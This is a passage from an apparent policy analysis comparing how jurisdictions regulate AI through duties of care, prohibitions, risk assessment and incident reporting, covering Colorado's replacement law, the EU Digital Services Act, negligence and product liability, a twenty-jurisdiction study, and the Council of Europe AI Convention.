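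The duty never took effect. After two failed attempts at reform, the legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The AI company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and on 27 April a judge temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced a replacement four days later. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, all within nine days (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

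The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no duty of reasonable care. From January 2027, the property company that scores tenants will have to tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain the software's role and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must look at the relevant evidence and not simply default to the software's output. This could help an individual disabled applicant who asks for a review, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the software rejects disabled people more often than other applicants.

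The replacement does address the inference that whatever the law omits is allowed. Complying with it is no defence under any other law, and it preserves claims for discrimination and under product liability law. It also prevents developers and deployers from using contracts to pass the cost of their own discrimination to each other. Enforcement resources are small, however. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

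#### What the states gave up

None of the original duties would have required the medicines chatbot's maker to correct the double-dose error. The duties in Texas and Colorado covered discrimination, and those in New York and California covered catastrophes. The states therefore rejected duties much narrower than a general duty of care for AI, which suggests that a general one would face even stronger opposition.

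Only Texas clearly fits the critics' prediction that bans will outlast the duties that accompany them. New York dropped a prohibition on release along with its duty to prevent critical harm, and Colorado had no comparable list of bans to keep. In all three states the main opposition was to strong obligations of any kind, so it is hard to blame red lines for the loss of the duties.

### Where open duties have survived

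#### Online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year. These include risks to health, children, elections and fundamental rights. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, and independent auditors check their compliance. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

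In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that let users earn points for watching videos and inviting friends, and exchange them for vouchers. No EU law specifically prohibited this, but the European Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not first assessed whether the rewards would be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the scheme within days. In August it promised to withdraw the scheme permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise legally binding.

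This is much better evidence than any of the American bills, because an open duty led a company to change what it did within four months. But the duty applies only to very large services. The clothing retailer whose assistant sends late-night offers has no such duty if it sells only its own stock.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services of all sizes that let users share content. They must assess the risk of illegal content and of content harmful to children, and take proportionate measures against both. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

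The British duty is less open-ended than it looks. In 2022, ministers dropped a proposed duty on material that is legal but harmful to adults, after objections that it would restrict free speech. The remaining safety duties for adults depend largely on criminal offences that Parliament has already defined. A company that follows Ofcom's code of practice also counts as having complied, so companies may treat the code as all they need to do. As passed, the Act covered chatbots mainly where they searched the web or let people share content with other users, and the medicines chatbot does neither.

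#### Negligence

The law of negligence has a wider scope than either Act, because it can apply to almost any careless conduct that injures someone. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test as an inequality. A defendant is careless if

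*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident without it, and *L* the loss it would cause. Suppose copying doses from the approved leaflet would cost the chatbot's maker €5,000, and would prevent a 1 in 50 chance of a €1 million injury. The expected loss is €20,000, so leaving out the precaution would be negligent. If the precaution cost €30,000 the company could leave it out under this formula, whereas a British employer under ALARP would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate.

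Courts have begun to apply negligence law to chatbots. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked to its chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her negligence and product liability claims to go ahead, although no statute had banned the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company had been negligent.

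#### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some victims by making manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care. It explicitly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after that date.

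A patient injured by the double-dose error could ask a court to order the chatbot's maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. The court could also presume a defect if the patient showed that one was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. These rules would apply whether or not the chatbot counted as high-risk under the AI Act.

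The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the rejected job applicant and the late-night shopper would have to rely on other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims involving AI.

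Both negligence and product liability depend on victims who know what happened and can afford to sue. They give a company a reason to prevent harm but don't require it to publish a risk assessment or admit an inspector. They impose binding duties on conduct that doesn't cross a red line, but courts check compliance only after someone has been hurt.

### The case against open duties

Companies complain that they can't know in advance what "reasonable" means. An open duty may also give officials too much discretion, as China's broad bottom lines do. The American clause limits both problems by requiring the regulator to prove that a hazard was recognised and that a feasible remedy existed. Regulators can also replace parts of the duty with specific rules as they learn more. Safety+Health says that greater use of OSHA's clause may lead to such rules, which are a sensible way to deal with hazards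 that turn out to be common.

Hindsight is a more serious difficulty, because accidents tend to look more predictable afterwards than they were. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), about three quarters of the participants who judged in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify a city's precautions. Among those who learned that the flood had happened, a majority found the city negligent for not taking them. An AI company could face the same bias after a rare failure. Its best protection is a dated safety case that gives the reasons against each safeguard it rejected. The Product Liability Directive generally offers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

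Legal uncertainty costs small firms more relative to their size, because a start-up needs much the same legal advice as a large company. The first Texas bill exempted small businesses, but a patient who takes a double dose because of a chatbot's advice suffers the same harm whatever the size of the company that made it. It would be better to offer small firms a simple procedure and treat following it as evidence of reasonable care. Colorado's 2024 presumption worked roughly like this. Any such presumption has to remain rebuttable, or companies could treat the procedure as another list to complete without looking for other dangers.

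The strongest argument against relying on open duties concerns harm that nobody can repair. Suppose a developer worth €50 billion is deciding whether to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is €1 billion. But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most €50 million. If it considers only its liability, it will refuse a €100 million safeguard, even one that would remove the whole risk.

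Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but insurers can also pay only so much, and no payment could undo a pandemic. Such dangers are the best argument for having red lines as well as a general duty of care. Liability works better for the medicines chatbot, because its maker can pay for the injuries it causes.

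## What twenty jurisdictions have enacted around their prohibitions

Most governments have to regulate AI models that companies in other countries build. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper from August 2026, counts the individual rules in 20 jurisdictions in that position. It is the broadest evidence available on how often bans and the duties around them become binding law. In these jurisdictions, bans become binding more often than the duties do, though mainly when they forbid a particular use of AI. Bans on dangerous capabilities are rarer and seldom binding.

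### How the researchers counted

The sample consists of the EU, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The researchers left out the United States and China because both have frontier developers. They chose the jurisdictions partly for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the percentages describe only these 20.

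The researchers counted provisions, each usually one section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill. For each provision they recorded who has to act, whether the text is binding and, for bans, how anyone would detect a breach. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish a country that has no duty from one that nobody has examined. By 30 July 2026 they had 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, drawn from 101 documents.

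A document qualified only if it defined general-purpose AI, or a type of it such as generative AI, or responded to risks specific to such models. This rule leaves out negligence and most other general law that applies to AI without mentioning it, so the count understates the duties companies have. It also leaves out ordinary criminal bans that don't expressly extend to AI, so it affects both sides of the comparison.

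The paper is a draft, and the researchers have not published the records of individual provisions, so outsiders can't easily check the counts. One of the five authors belongs to The Future Society, which co-organises the Global Call, and Segerie helped to verify the findings. Several of the results are awkward for the campaign, so these ties matter less than they otherwise would.

### Which rules are binding

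Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of those 85 and Brazil has 18, while ten of the jurisdictions have none of their own. The table groups the provisions into the study's four areas, and some provisions belong to more than one.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | Provisions | In binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Duties to assess risks that could cause serious incidents or disrupt a whole sector | About 63 | 10 |
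| Evaluation | Duties to test AI or check claims about it | 136 | 6 |
| Prohibitions and detection | Bans, and duties to watch for serious incidents | 183, including 127 bans | More than 60 |
| Incident reporting | Duties to report serious harm after it happens | 27 | About 5 |

The paper doesn't give the first total or the number of binding prohibitions, but both follow from its other numbers. The other three areas account for only about 21 of the 85 binding provisions, which leaves about 64 for prohibitions and detection. On these figures, about a third of the provisions in that area are binding, compared with roughly a sixth for risk assessment, a fifth for incident reporting and a twenty-fifth for evaluation.

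The difference is larger for bans on uses. The researchers found 90 of these and 24 bans on capabilities. The other 13 bans forbid a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities.

This gives critics of red lines some support, since a company in one of these countries may well face an enforceable ban on a few uses but only advice about testing.

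However, the researchers suggest that existing law explains this more simply than a preference for bans. Prohibitions are most common where criminal or online-safety law already forbade the same conduct without AI. A legislature that has banned sexual images of children can add AI-generated images with a short amendment, and the police and courts already know how to enforce the ban. A duty to test a language model has no such history, so the legislature has to decide who must test, what counts as passing and who checks.

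The same explanation fits the gaps in the bans themselves. The researchers found only one prohibition on helping people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. No ban in the sample takes effect at a defined level of capability. The red lines that IDAIS and the Global Call prioritise are therefore nearly absent from these countries' civilian AI rules, although some may exist in defence and national security law, which the study excludes.

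### Who would notice a breach

A binding ban has little effect if nobody looks for breaches, and 56% of the bans do not indicate how anyone would find one. Of the rest, over half rely on the regulated company or body to monitor itself, and only 14% (about eight bans) name a separate monitor. One such monitor is the returning officer who runs an election in Singapore.

Absolute bans are the least likely to have a means of detecting violations. Of the 39, 27 have none, because they tend to come from criminal statutes and ethics charters that depend on someone complaining. Bans with conditions attached more often belong to a regulatory system that already has inspectors. This supports the proponents' view that prohibitions need a wider system around them, though it also shows how often legislators have left that system out.

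The other three areas also have weaknesses. Two thirds of the evaluation provisions allow or require self-assessment, and most of those that call for safety tests set no pass mark. Eleven jurisdictions have created a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the models that companies choose to submit and cannot order companies to change them.

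Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require anyone to send the results to a named authority. Nearly half of the assessment duties fall on public authorities, which usually observe models after release.

The researchers looked for four elements of incident reporting: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. No jurisdiction has made any body responsible for comparing reports across companies. If five medication chatbots from different makers told patients to take a double dose, each maker might report its own cases, but nobody would be responsible for noticing that the chatbots shared a fault.

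Eleven jurisdictions have at least one provision in every area, counting France and Germany through EU law. Only the EU, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in each. Even that is a poor guide to legal force. For example, all 12 of the United Kingdom's binding provisions are in two statutes, on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

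### South Korea's duties on developers

South Korea is the only country in the sample whose own law imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. France and Germany have such duties only through the EU. The Korean rules are in a Framework Act on AI, promulgated in January 2025, and an Enforcement Decree of January 2026.

Korea has five of the ten binding provisions on risk assessment across the 20 jurisdictions. They require AI businesses, including developers and companies that deploy AI, to assess and manage risks. The provisions cover risks below the red lines, in areas such as public health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights and financial stability, and do not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

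Some of Korea's duties apply only to the most advanced models. These models must be trained with at least 10^26 operations, be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk is one-tenth as high, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the EU's duties for such models but outside Korea's class.

The paper contradicts itself on evaluation duties. According to its abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Its detailed findings, however, list Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act as one of two binding evaluation provisions that apply to them. Under either account, no other country in the sample imposes such a duty on developers through its domestic law.

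Korea relies more on restrictions than on outright bans, and most of its prohibitions name some means of detection. Incident reporting is its weakest area. The Framework Act and its decree create no reporting channel, and the only reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these, financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could become systemic has happened or may happen. Covering incidents before they happen is unusually strict, but the guidelines carry no penalty. When the researchers finished, the government was consulting on a draft notice for developers of the most advanced models that might fill part of the gap.

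### Brazil's bans and its unfinished bill

Brazil had 14 prohibitions by July 2026, and 12 of them are worded as outright bans. It also had three binding instruments in force, which cover crime, elections and the courts. The electoral rules require people who distribute synthetic campaign material to assess risk, but they don't require this of the developer of the model that made it.

The rules for the courts are much more complete. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which governs Brazil's judiciary, adopted a resolution that covers all four areas. Courts must assess the risks of the AI they adopt, and auditors must check the impact assessments. Courts must also report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and may have to take corrective action. (The paper's analysis treats the resolution as binding, although its reference list labels it soft law.)

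Private developers have no comparable duties under these rules. A general AI bill introduced in May 2023 would require them to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents. It was still before the legislature more than three years later, and it would leave the reporting deadline to a sectoral authority.

A Brazilian court that used a chatbot to summarise case files would therefore have to look for errors and report serious ones. The AI rules in the study would not require this of the medicines chatbot's maker, though it might be liable under general consumer law. Brazil comes closer than South Korea to what critics fear, because its bans are in force while the duties on developers are not. But nothing in the study suggests that the bans delayed the bill.

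### Whether bans crowd out duties

Binding bans do not appear to displace other binding duties. The EU has the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the sample, and it also has binding duties on developers in all three of the other areas. Brazil, second in binding provisions overall, has at least imposed duties on its courts. Ten jurisdictions have no binding prohibitions or other binding duties of their own.

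Peru fits the critics' prediction best, with a binding criminal ban and no provisions in the other three areas. Nigeria's draft bill, by contrast, would require risk assessment and evaluation but contains no prohibition. Twenty hand-picked jurisdictions can't settle whether governments trade off bans against duties, but the pattern suggests that a government's willingness to pass binding AI law at all matters more than any such trade-off.

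The United Arab Emirates shows what can happen to capability-based red lines without that willingness. It accounts for ten of the 24 capability bans, more than any other jurisdiction. Its ethics guidance opposes AI that can autonomously hurt or deceive people. But its only two binding provisions are in the data protection rules of a financial free zone in Dubai, and it does not require anyone to report serious incidents. Manheim's complaint about red lines that lack force applies to most of the Emirati list.

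Some non-binding duties affect conduct, so a rule's legal form is an imperfect guide to its effect. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", partly because the government is also a customer. In Chile, according to another interviewee, chatbots on commercial websites began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency recommended it. Banks also have a reason to follow non-binding guidance, since a supervisor will probably question a bank that ignores it at their next meeting. These accounts come from very few interviews, but they suggest that counting only binding provisions understates the duties companies follow.

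### A treaty that puts risk management first

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. It is the first binding international treaty on AI, and it starts with risk management, whereas most red-line proposals start with prohibitions. Article 16 requires each party to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with those values, but the treaty itself doesn't list any prohibited uses.

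Suppose a government uses software to choose which welfare claimants to investigate, and the software picks out immigrants far more often than others with similar records. Under Article 16, the government would have to assess that risk and take measures to reduce it. If no safeguard worked well enough, it would have to consider whether to ban the use. A ban would be one possible outcome of risk management, much as Randolph and Rotenberg recommend, and the government would have a duty to reduce the risk whether or not it imposed one.

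The study of 20 jurisdictions doesn't count the Convention, because the treaty covers AI systems in general and has no provisions specific to general-purpose models. It is still the clearest international example of the arrangement the proponents' reply describes.

The Convention has not entered into force, although the Council of Europe promotes it as a global framework that is already in place. It needs five ratifications, including three by members of the Council of Europe, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). By late October, the EU was the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, as the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs four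 more ratifications, including three by members.

The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, have a weaker obligation for now. Under the general law of treaties, they must not defeat the Convention's object and purpose. Once the Convention is in force, a conference of the parties will interpret it and monitor its application, but Portfolio notes that this body will be neither a court nor an authority that can impose sanctions.

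Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the Convention to have limited effect because it exempts most private-sector activity and national security. Its principles and obligations apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party may either apply those provisions or address the risks in some other way.

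Three signatories' declarations show how much this choice matters. Norway has said it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, according to its declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database. For a company that sells hiring software in the EU, the treaty's call for risk management therefore largely amounts to the AI Act's high-risk duties, which the EU has postponed until December 2027.
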